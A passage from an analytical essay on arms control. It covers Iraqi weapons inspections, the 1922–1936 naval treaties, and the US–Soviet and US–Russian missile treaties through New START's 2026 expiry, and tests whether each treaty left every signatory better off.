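There is strong evidence that inspections threatened the regime, but it is less clear that Iraq would otherwise have cooperated fully. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also draws on captured Iraqi records, argues that the main obstacle was Iraq's growing belief that the United States would never lift sanctions, whatever Iraq did. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, along with records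 that could have proved it. It then admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it feared that new admissions would bring more punishment. It disclosed much more after the defection in 1995, and foreign governments became more suspicious.

American officials gave him grounds for this view. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concern for the regime's safety explains Iraq's behaviour better in the later years, especially after 1998, than in the early 1990s. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Iraq doubted that it would receive its share of the surplus. A reward that a state doesn't expect gives it no reason to comply, however little the inspectors learn.

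Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a similar bind, in which both further admissions and continued denial kept the sanctions in place. She adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. Even with permission to reveal information, some feared that doing so might anger Saddam. Inspectors could therefore meet resistance that the leadership had not ordered.

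Even full inspection might not have satisfied the United States. Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site for much less than the cost of a war, and point out that an American-led survey group managed such a search after the invasion. But that group worked in an occupied country, so its success doesn't show that inspectors could have done the same while Saddam was in power.

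The answer also depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's supposed weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Proof that Iraq had disarmed would have removed the main motive for war only if the first school is right.

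### Other explanations

Many scholars of the Cold War blamed domestic politics for the lack of agreements, since hawks could block any treaty they thought the other side might violate. Coe and Vaynman reply that this disagreement was hard to resolve only because of the trade-off. If inspection had revealed nothing beyond compliance, the superpowers could have adopted whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious faction on either side. This argument applies when hawks object to weak monitoring, but not when they object to what the other side would get in return. In the Iraqi case, a former State Department official recalled that a hostile Congress would have fiercely resisted any major loosening of sanctions. Better monitoring might not have changed that.

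Others argue that governments use arms control to gain an advantage, or avoid it because they hope to win the arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible. If both sides know that A would win the race, they can sign a treaty that leaves A ahead and save the money. But if each side expects to win, as the governments in the desert dispute did, no fixed settlement will satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman leave this problem out by assuming that both states know everything except whether B is secretly building the weapon.

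Another explanation is that the rivals want incompatible things. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their militaries to do so. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least. He also accuses Moscow of using treaties to gain an advantage and of repeatedly cheating on them.

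The states in Coe and Vaynman's model already have sharply conflicting aims, since any share of the disputed benefit that one gains, the other loses. A deal can still help both because conflict is destructive and arming is expensive. They argue that with sufficient monitoring, it doesn't matter whether either side wants to overturn the existing order, because the other would catch any cheating and respond. Past Soviet and Russian cheating may therefore show that monitoring was too weak, not that agreement was impossible. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger if the weapons themselves would let a state remake the world order. A state would then gain so much by cheating that even the most inspection it could bear might not deter it.

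Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks the difficulty begins before anyone discusses inspection. Each government wants the best possible terms, and worries that seeming eager for a deal will lead its rival to demand concessions on other disputes, such as the war in Ukraine. It may hold out if it doesn't think going without an agreement is very dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and they note that their results depend only on whether there is a surplus, not on how the states divide it. Real governments have to agree on the division, and they may fail even when each could monitor the other without learning anything else.

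## Did the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 leave every signatory better off?

In February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited each country's capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns. The treaty stopped an arms race that none of them could comfortably afford, and the records suggest that each government expected to gain. But the treaty was not a safe Pareto improvement, because some signatories had a realistic chance of doing better without it.

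### What the powers agreed

The treaty's text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, set these limits.

| | Capital ships kept at first | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **British Empire** | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
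| **France** | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The 1922 treaty limited the three largest navies to capital ship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3. They had to scrap the capital ships they were not allowed to keep, including those under construction. They had six months to strip a condemned ship of its guns and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. With a few exceptions, they could not begin replacing the ships they kept until 1931. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

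The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The promise covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands.

### The race they expected

*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, eds., 1994) describes what each government thought might happen if the talks failed. In 1916 the US Congress had authorised a navy as strong as any in the world, and by 1921 the United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers. Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers under its eight-eight programme.

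Britain had stopped building capital ships after the First World War, partly in the hope that the Americans would stop too. They did not, and in the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided to compete. It expected to need eight to twelve new ships. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, compared the decision to the one Britain faced in 1914. Even the Admiralty projected that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race, and Britain already owed American lenders a huge war debt.

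The main uncertainty was whether Congress would keep paying for warships. Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, reports that President Warren Harding's administration doubted that it would. Some scholars have called the treaty irrelevant, arguing that tight budgets would have ended the race anyway. Maurer disagrees, because Harding had a plan in case the talks failed. He wanted to open the conference with an offer so generous that, if other countries refused it, Congress would blame them and pay for the ships. He told a journalist that if it came to a race, the United States would "go to it". So once the Americans had made their offer, the failure of the talks would have made a race more likely.

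France and Italy couldn't afford to join a race to build capital ships. French planners worried mainly about Italy, which lay close to the route between France and its North African colonies. Italy wanted equality with France at the lowest possible tonnage.

### Whose judgement counts as Japan's?

Japan's delegates disagreed about whether the treaty was a gain. Their leader, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, was the navy minister and had drawn up the eight-eight programme. By 1919 he was telling a parliamentary committee that Japan could not compete with the United States. He thought that victory in a long modern war would depend on industry and trade, and that Japan's security depended above all on avoiding war with America. When Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed limiting Japan's fleet to 60% of the size of America's, Katō decided at once that Japan had to accept. According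 to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, published by the Japanese government archive JACAR, he then proposed the limit on Pacific bases.

The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), insisted on 70%. Japanese planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the fleet defending Japan. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's if Japan had 70% of American strength, and 1.67 times as strong if Japan had 60%. The navy therefore thought that ten percentage points could decide a war. Katō Kanji also argued that Japan needed a large fleet before a war began because American industry could build warships so quickly during one. He considered it humiliating for a sovereign state to accept less than equality.

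His military arguments are reasons to prefer a treaty at 70% to one at 60%, but all three tests depend on whether Japan did better at 60% than with no treaty. His own view of American industry suggests that Japan would have fallen further behind in a race. The limit on bases also made the lower ratio less dangerous, because the American fleet would have no strong base near Japan from which to fight. His objection about honour is harder to answer, because accepting formal inferiority harms a government that minds it, however the race would have gone.

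The ordinary test is whether each signatory expected to gain, so it needs a rule about whose expectations count. A reasonable rule is to use the judgement of those with the authority to commit the state and the responsibility for weighing all its interests. In Japan this was the cabinet, and by its judgement the country gained. Katō Tomosaburō had the cabinet's approval, along with that of Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the navy's most revered figure. Katō Kanji had tried to go around Katō Tomosaburō by cabling his objections directly to the naval staff. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Takahashi Korekiyo, the prime minister, welcomed the treaty because it would reduce military spending and leave "a little surplus for the future".

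But official policy soon moved closer to Katō Kanji's view. In February 1923 the army and navy staffs secured a new defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy and described a clash as inevitable. Katō Tomosaburō, by then prime minister and seriously ill, reluctantly consented and died that August. The cabinet's judgement in 1922 is the right basis for deciding whether Japan expected to gain by signing, but a poor guide to whether Japan would keep the treaty, because that depended on officials who had opposed it and might later take charge.

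### What the codebreakers learned

The Americans knew how far Japan's negotiators could retreat. The codebreaker Herbert Yardley and his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the US Army. The US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* says the messages revealed the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Hughes could therefore refuse 70% without much fear that the Japanese would walk out.

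At 70% of the American limit, Japan would have had 367,500 tons of capital ships instead of 315,000, a difference of one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. The codebreakers may not deserve credit for the difference, though. The US Department of Defense history notes that Britain and the United States both wanted 5:5:3 and had strong bargaining positions, and that the *New York Times* had already guessed the lowest ratio Japan would accept. If Katō Tomosaburō decided to accept 60% as soon as he heard the offer, American firmness may only have shortened the negotiations.

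The messages are also unusually good evidence that Japan passed the ordinary test. They suggest that the Japanese government preferred 60% to no treaty, and it had little reason to posture for a rival in secret instructions to its own negotiators.

A negotiator who knows the other side's limit can take almost all the gain from a deal and still leave the other side willing to sign, but Hughes did not take that much. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, although the United States and Britain each got two modern ships in return. Maurer concludes that the limit on bases left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. The US Department of Defense history argues that Japan did better in naval matters than the United States or Britain, because it scrapped far fewer ships and would have fallen well behind in a naval race.

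### Why France resented a treaty it could live with

Hughes left France out of the first round of bargaining, then offered it half the 350,000 tons it wanted and no more than he offered Italy. Charles Maurras, a leader of the nationalist right, called the Washington conference a second Trafalgar. Aristide Briand's government fell in January 1922, partly because of anger over the conference. This looks like evidence that France expected to lose by signing.

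French ministers' private statements suggest the opposite. Joel Blatt, in Goldstein and Maurer, describes a meeting of the French defence council on 26 December 1921. The navy minister said he would not spend one centime on the capital ships the treaty allowed France. The navy had decided more than a year earlier to give priority to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Briand said the limits would keep the larger navies from moving further ahead. The council insisted only on the right to build 330,000 tons of light ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain rejected those figures and then refused any limit on the total tonnage of light ships, so France was free to build what it wanted. Blatt concludes that the French lost little besides prestige.

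The French mostly resented getting less than they thought a great power deserved, rather than less than they would have had without the treaty. The loss of prestige still counts as part of France's payoff, but Briand's government knew about it when it accepted the limits.

Because France was under pressure to sign, its signature is weaker evidence that the treaty left it better off. Hughes warned Briand that the whole agreement might depend on France, and hinted that the United States might respond financially if he refused. Briand worried about France's war debts. If the threat persuaded him, his acceptance shows only that he preferred the treaty to being blamed for wrecking it. The council's discussion is better evidence, because it shows that Briand and the navy had reasons to accept the limits that did not depend on the threat.

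Italy had less to complain about. It gained formal equality with a richer rival that could have outbuilt it.

### Applying the three tests

All five governments were probably better off in the ordinary sense. Britain avoided a race it feared it would lose. Buckley argues that Hughes got the United States a better ratio by agreeing not to build than he could have by building, because Congress was so reluctant to pay for new ships.

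The treaty also passes the shared-belief test, which requires one set of beliefs on which everyone gains. If all five governments had expected a naval race to be expensive and to leave their navies in roughly the same relative positions as the treaty did, each would have gained by getting the same result for less money. This belief was plausible, and it does not require any two governments to each expect to beat the other.

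The strict test fails if any signatory did worse than in some live default outcome. Three such outcomes matter most.

| Without the treaty | Who might have done better | Evidence that the outcome was live |
|---|---|---|
| Congress pays for the full 1916 programme | The United States, which would have the strongest fleet | Harding was ready to build, and the Admiralty thought that Britain could not keep up |
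| Congress stops paying, and Britain and Japan also hold back | Britain, which would keep its larger fleet without a costly race | Britain had stopped building in the hope that others would follow |
| Congress stops paying, but Japan keeps building | Japan, which might reach 70% of American strength | Japan had an approved building programme, though Katō Tomosaburō doubted that it could pay for it |

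The clearest failure is in the middle row. The United States would have had to pay heavily for naval supremacy and might not have been better off for it. Japan would have faced a similar cost. But if Congress had lost interest and Japan had held back, Britain would have saved its money and kept its lead without granting the Americans equality. Lloyd George had based his naval policy on that hope. It was fading by late 1920, but he still thought the Americans might agree to limits.

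The treaty settled the result in advance, like the plan to fix the desert payoffs at 1 each. A safe treaty would have had to leave each navy with the same relative strength it would have had after a race, at lower cost, and nobody could know what that strength would have been.

Some British critics thought the treaty was a bad bargain even on average. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, warned that if shipyards stood idle during the ten-year building holiday, Britain might be unable to rearm afterward. The historian Corelli Barnett later argued that Britain should have renewed its alliance with Japan and built more ships. His alternative would have left Britain in a naval race with the United States while in debt to it, the outcome Lloyd George most wanted to avoid.

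### Why the powers could limit ships but not armies

The treaty could work without inspectors because capital ships were hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman point out that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The Admiralty thought there could be no real doubt about how many ships a country had or how large their guns were. Small breaches of the tonnage limits were harder to detect but mattered less.

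Governments discussed limits on land and air forces too, but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could quickly expand its army with trained reservists, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so outsiders could not easily tell peaceful activity from preparation for war. Inspectors could have told the difference, since Allied inspectors had successfully monitored such limits in Germany after the First World War.

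Britain refused to accept similar inspections at home. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that France would lose confidence in Britain's promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to help defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The inspections would thus have exposed the weaknesses that made these governments want protection.

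### Competition moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number a country could build. Britain and Japan built many more, while the United States built few. The US Department of Defense history estimates that the real balance between Britain, the United States and Japan slipped almost to 5:4:3. On those figures Japan had about 75% of American strength, more than Katō Kanji had demanded. Buckley calculates that the United States could have added $100 million a year to a naval budget of about $350 million, but three administrations chose not to build up to the treaty limits.

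The treaty did not cause all of this competition. France had already planned to build light ships before the conference, and would not have accepted a treaty that stopped it. But the limits on battleships encouraged Japan to look for other ways to offset American strength. Its navy planned to use large submarines to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. So some of the money the treaty saved went into new rivalries, which brought back some of the danger in another form.

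A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to close the gap but collapsed. Britain offered to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, but it wanted many of them to protect its global empire and proposed a higher total tonnage than any American government would pay to match. The Americans wanted Britain to cut its fleet to a size that Congress would fund. Japan asked for 70% of British and American strength in lighter ships.

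The powers tried again in London in 1930. The resulting treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, postponed the replacement of battleships until after 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan's cabinet had wanted 70% of American tonnage both in heavy cruisers and overall. It settled for 60% in heavy cruisers and about 70% overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

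Whether Britain gained in 1930 again depends on whose values count. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, gave up more than his naval advisers wanted because he hoped to win American support for wider disarmament. According to the US Department of Defense history, his concessions crippled British sea power in the long run. British codebreakers read the other delegations' telegrams throughout the conference, but this was of little use because MacDonald had accepted many American demands before it began and did not want to push his rivals to their limits.

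### Why Japan left

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. Only the United States, France and Britain signed the replacement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (reproduced by NavWeaps). The battleship race resumed.

Katō Kanji could have said that this proved him right and that the treaties had never benefited Japan. Some evidence supports that view. Naval planners had rejected the 60% ratio from the beginning, and the cuts caused lasting bitterness. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Three of the young officers in the plot that killed Japan's prime minister in May 1932 came from classes that the cuts had affected most.

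By 1934, two changes had made the treaties worth less to Japan than they had been in the 1920s. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, which made a confrontation with the United States more likely and a stronger fleet more valuable. And earlier in 1934 Congress had authorised enough ships to bring the American navy up to the treaty limits, so Japan could no longer count on the Americans to leave part of their allowance unused.

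The people making the judgement had also changed. In 1930 Katō Kanji, chief of the naval staff, tried to take his objections to the London treaty directly to the Emperor. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the staff and signed, but within a few years opponents of the treaties controlled the navy. They valued naval strength more, and agreement with the United States less, than the cabinet of 1922 had. Their decision to leave does not show that the earlier cabinet was wrong to think Japan would lose a race it could not afford.

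Hindsight is no more reliable for the other signatories. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the treaties helped delay British and American rearmament in the 1930s, which was a serious disadvantage once war came. Beatty had foreseen part of this problem when he warned about idle shipyards. But the governments of 1922 could not have known how dangerous the 1930s would be, and Britain and the United States could have started rebuilding sooner within the limits they had accepted.

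## Did the US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties leave both sides better off?

Washington and Moscow probably both expected to gain from each of their best-known missile treaties when they signed it, and the gains did not depend on their disagreeing about who would win. But only the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty came close to being safe for both. Like the naval treaties, these agreements are no longer in force. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, signed in 2010, expired on 5 February 2026.

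### What Nixon expected from a race in missile defences

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. An interim agreement froze the number of silos and submarine tubes each could use to launch long-range missiles.

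Nixon had promised voters he would restore American superiority. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would produce missile defences far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen major sites. At that point both men wanted to compete with the Soviet Union in missile defence because they expected to win.

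That August the Senate split 50–50 over money for Safeguard's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break the tie. Laird and Packard now expected Congress to pay for about two sites, while the Soviet Union would be free to build more, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold both countries to the same level. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had already told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

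The Soviet side is harder to judge. Soviet leaders at first rejected President Lyndon Johnson's proposal for talks, but when Nixon's negotiators proposed very low limits on missile defences in April 1970, the Soviets accepted the idea at once. They may have feared American technology, or doubted that defences were worth the money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls the evidence on their motives limited and mixed, but finds some reason to believe they still hoped for a margin of nuclear superiority.

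Nixon's officials supported the treaty for opposite reasons. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought missile defences were inherently dangerous and wanted to prevent them permanently. Laird and Packard wanted to hold back the Soviet Union until American technology and Congress were ready. They therefore insisted on keeping a test site and on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. This is close to what Mongin called spurious unanimity, because each camp expected the treaty to help bring about the future it wanted and the other opposed. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also came to support the treaty, because they thought limits on defences would make deep cuts in missiles possible.

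### Applying the tests to SALT I and the ABM Treaty

By Nixon's judgement, the agreements pass the ordinary test for the United States. The best evidence that they also pass it for the Soviet Union is that it quickly accepted low and equal limits.

The treaty also passes the shared-belief test. Suppose both governments had expected that, without it, each would build defences and then more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. They would have ended up in roughly the same relative positions after spending far more money, so both would gain by stopping early. The withdrawal clause complicates this, because any advantage the United States got by leaving at a good moment would come at Soviet expense. No shared belief could make both sides gain from that part of the bargain. The treaty still passes because it also saved both sides money for thirty years.

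The agreements probably fail the strict test. By the summer of 1970, debate in the Senate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended missile fields. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and the negotiators spent most of a year on this demand and a later one for two to one. By then Laird and Packard wanted thousands of small interceptors next to American missile silos, while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality. Still, senior officials had planned for a race that they thought the United States could win, and the United States gave up that chance by signing the treaty. The Soviet Union gave up the chance that Congress would refuse to pay for any American defences.

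The limits on launchers depended heavily on what each side could see. In 1964 the two governments discussed freezing their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Coe and Vaynman explain that the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused, while American officials privately worried that inspectors would learn too much about American warheads. By 1972 each side could use satellites to count silos and submarines without the other's permission. Neither could reliably count the missiles themselves this way, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

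Coe and Vaynman conclude that satellites made the agreement possible. They also say the earlier attempt failed partly because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, and the interim agreement let it keep about 1,600 land-based launchers while the United States kept about 1,050. Both explanations fit the facts, and comparing two negotiations can't show which mattered more.

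The agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. Some of the competition moved to what the limits left out, as it had with cruisers after 1922.

### Why the early talks on intermediate-range missiles failed

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets across Europe. The United States planned to answer with cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a ballistic missile based in West Germany. The first talks on limiting these weapons ran from 1980 to 1983.

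Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to inspection. Mobile missiles were small and could move at night, so satellites could not track them. Washington proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of almost any missile-related site. The Soviet government believed the inspectors would look for weaknesses in weapons the treaty allowed. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

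The two sides were also far apart on terms. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side keep any such missiles. The Soviet Union already had hundreds in place and the new American ones had not yet arrived, so it would have scrapped existing missiles in exchange for the United States cancelling planned ones. Large protests in Western Europe also gave Soviet leaders some hope that the American missiles would never come. When the first ones arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that Washington sometimes proposed inspections insincerely, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad. So the first round might have failed even if inspection had posed no danger.

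The evidence is stronger for the second round, from 1985 to 1987, because arguments over inspection delayed the treaty after the negotiators had settled its other terms.

### How inspection became acceptable

In 1986 the United States began to scale back its demands. It proposed close inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the inspections would detect enough.

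The Soviet leadership changed its mind for a different reason. Coe and Vaynman use memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings to show that political leaders came to distrust the military's objections. The leaders concluded that the generals mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would do little to weaken the country.

So better technology explains only part of the agreement. The Soviet generals had presented a risk to themselves as a risk to the state. Military organisations have their own reasons for secrecy, so a government's estimate of the harm openness would do depends on who supplies it.

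### Why the Soviet Union gave up more missiles

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To comply, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

The INF Treaty eliminated 1,846 Soviet missiles and only 846 American ones, but the two sides' missiles posed very different threats. As Coe and Vaynman point out, the Pershing II could hit the Soviet leadership in Moscow with very little warning. The SS-20 could hit many targets in Europe but could not reach Washington. Suppose the Soviet government valued each of its own missiles at 1 and thought each American missile did it harm worth *h*. It would gain from the treaty if 846*h* were more than 1,846, so *h* had to exceed about 2.2. The United States would gain if each Soviet missile did it and its allies harm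 worth more than about 0.46 of the value of one American missile. Both conditions could easily hold at once.

This ignores differences among the missiles on each side. Only 234 of the American missiles were Pershing IIs, and most of the others were slower cruise missiles. Many of the Soviet missiles were old or had shorter ranges. But it still shows why unequal cuts can benefit the side that cuts more.

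Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West while he tried to reform a failing economy. Until February 1987 he insisted that any deal also restrict Reagan's research on missile defence. He then dropped that condition, which suggests that he valued removing the missiles for its own sake. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes, however, that some observers saw his concessions as those of a politically weak leader who accepted poor terms abroad in return for benefits at home. If they are right, the deal may not have benefited the Soviet state, even though it benefited Gorbachev.

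The treaty passes the ordinary test because both leaders judged that it left their side better off. It also passes the shared-belief test because both sides avoided the cost of further deployments and the danger of a crisis with very short warning times, and neither benefit required them to disagree about the future.

Under the strict test, Reagan's 1981 proposal was not safe for the Soviet Union, which could then realistically hope to keep its missiles and face no new American ones. By 1987 the American missiles were in place and that hope had gone. The likely alternatives to the INF Treaty were to keep both sides' missiles or to add more, and Gorbachev thought the treaty was better than either. It is less clear that the United States gained, because some prominent Americans, including Nixon and Kissinger, worried that removing the missiles would weaken the American promise to defend Europe,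 though Reagan disagreed. By the judgement of the two men who signed it, the treaty may have been a safe Pareto improvement, but proving this would require knowing how the standoff in Europe would otherwise have ended.

### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START limited each country to 1,550 nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data about their forces and told each other about missile launches. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years.

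Both governments signed the treaty and later extended it, which suggests that they expected to gain. Both could have gained even if they held the same beliefs, because each avoided the expense of matching whatever the other built and could plan with better information.

The strict test is harder to pass because the limits did not burden both sides equally. In their first exchange of data, in February 2011, the United States declared 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 521. Only the United States had to reduce its total. American critics objected that an ageing Russian arsenal would have stayed below the limit anyway. An American government that wanted to keep its lead and thought Russia couldn't afford to catch up would have preferred no treaty. Barack Obama's administration cared more about predictability, so the treaty may have been safe in its judgement, though not in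 its opponents'.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. *Гатилов* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, gives Moscow's reasons. Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty and said circumstances had changed because Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with the help of NATO specialists. It promised to respect the numerical limits and give notice of long-range missile launches, but refused to admit inspectors.

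Moscow's stated reason fits the trade-off between transparency and security, though it may have wanted mainly to punish Washington for arming Ukraine. The inspections had not changed since 2011, but the information they could reveal had become more dangerous because Russia now believed that the inspectors' government was helping an enemy strike the same bases. Russia kept the part of the treaty that did not require openness. Compliance with that part was harder to verify without inspections, because satellites can count silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile.

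### What has replaced New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. He also asked Washington not to upset the balance of deterrence, in particular by building up its missile defences, according to Fakti.bg's summary of Reuters reporting (*Reuters*, 2026). Agreeing to that would have been a large concession for Donald Trump, who had ordered a nationwide missile defence earlier that year. The ABM Treaty had settled the dispute over defences for three decades, but Russia was now asking for restraint on them in return for limiting missiles.

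Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally accepted it. On the day the treaty expired, he said the two countries should instead work on a "new, improved and modernized Treaty", as quoted in The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. The next day the Kremlin said that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need for quick talks. It also said that any extension would have to be formal. American officials met their Russian counterparts in Geneva later that month and planned a similar meeting with China.

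Little came of this. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds for saying that arms control dialogue would resume, the state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). As of December 2026, no binding agreement limits American or Russian long-range nuclear forces. Russia has said it intends to stay within the old limits, but it considers neither country obliged to do so.

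The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from an American advocacy group, proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would save all five money, but it would not be a safe improvement for China. According to stol.it's *USA sprechen mit Russland und China über atomare Abrüstung*, Trump expects China's arsenal to match the American one within five years. China would have to give up that prospect and remain far behind the United States.

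### Why the United States left

A government that leaves a treaty may still have been right to expect a gain when it signed, as with Japan and the naval treaties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of an arms race, mutual restraint gives each state 3 and mutual building gives each 2, so both gain by signing. If B starts to cheat, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by building, so A leaves. If neither cheats but a third state arms, each signatory loses *c* by leaving the newcomer's weapons unanswered. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − *c*, and the treaty is no longer worth keeping once *c* exceeds 1.

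These explanations predict different behaviour. If cheating ended the gain, the departing state should be willing to return once its rival complies. If a third state's weapons ended it, the departing state should want that state in any new agreement. If there was never a gain, records from before the signing should show officials' doubts.

| Treaty and departure | Doubts at the start | Cheating | States outside the treaty |
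|---|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty, 2002** | Pentagon officials hoped to leave once better defences were ready | The Soviet Union built an illegal radar in the 1980s | States with small missile arsenals worried Washington |
| **INF Treaty, 2019** | Some Americans feared for the defence of Europe | Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned missile | China had built many missiles of the banned ranges |
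| **New START, 2026** | Critics objected that only the United States had to cut launchers | Russia refused inspections from 2023 | Washington wanted China included |

Soviet cheating did not end the ABM Treaty, since the United States stayed in it for more than a decade after the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk was a violation. By the late 1990s many conservatives believed that American missile-defence technology was ready for serious testing, and that the threat from countries such as North Korea made even a small system worth deploying. Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty to allow this, but Russia refused. George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001.

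*The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the withdrawal was in some ways the natural result of the treaty's founding compromise, since Laird and Packard had always meant it to be temporary. In their view, the United States had still gained, because the treaty had held back Soviet defences for decades while American research continued. An exit clause shifts risk from a state that may want to leave a treaty to one that wants to stay. Russia had more reason to complain, because it lost the treaty's protection just as the United States became ready to do without it.

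It is harder to say why the United States left the INF Treaty. It publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, but did not leave until 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained about China, which was never a party to the treaty. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles of the ranges the treaty had banned to the Philippines, which suggests that China was a large part of the motive. But if Russia was cheating, the United States had reason to leave whatever China did, so both explanations could be true.

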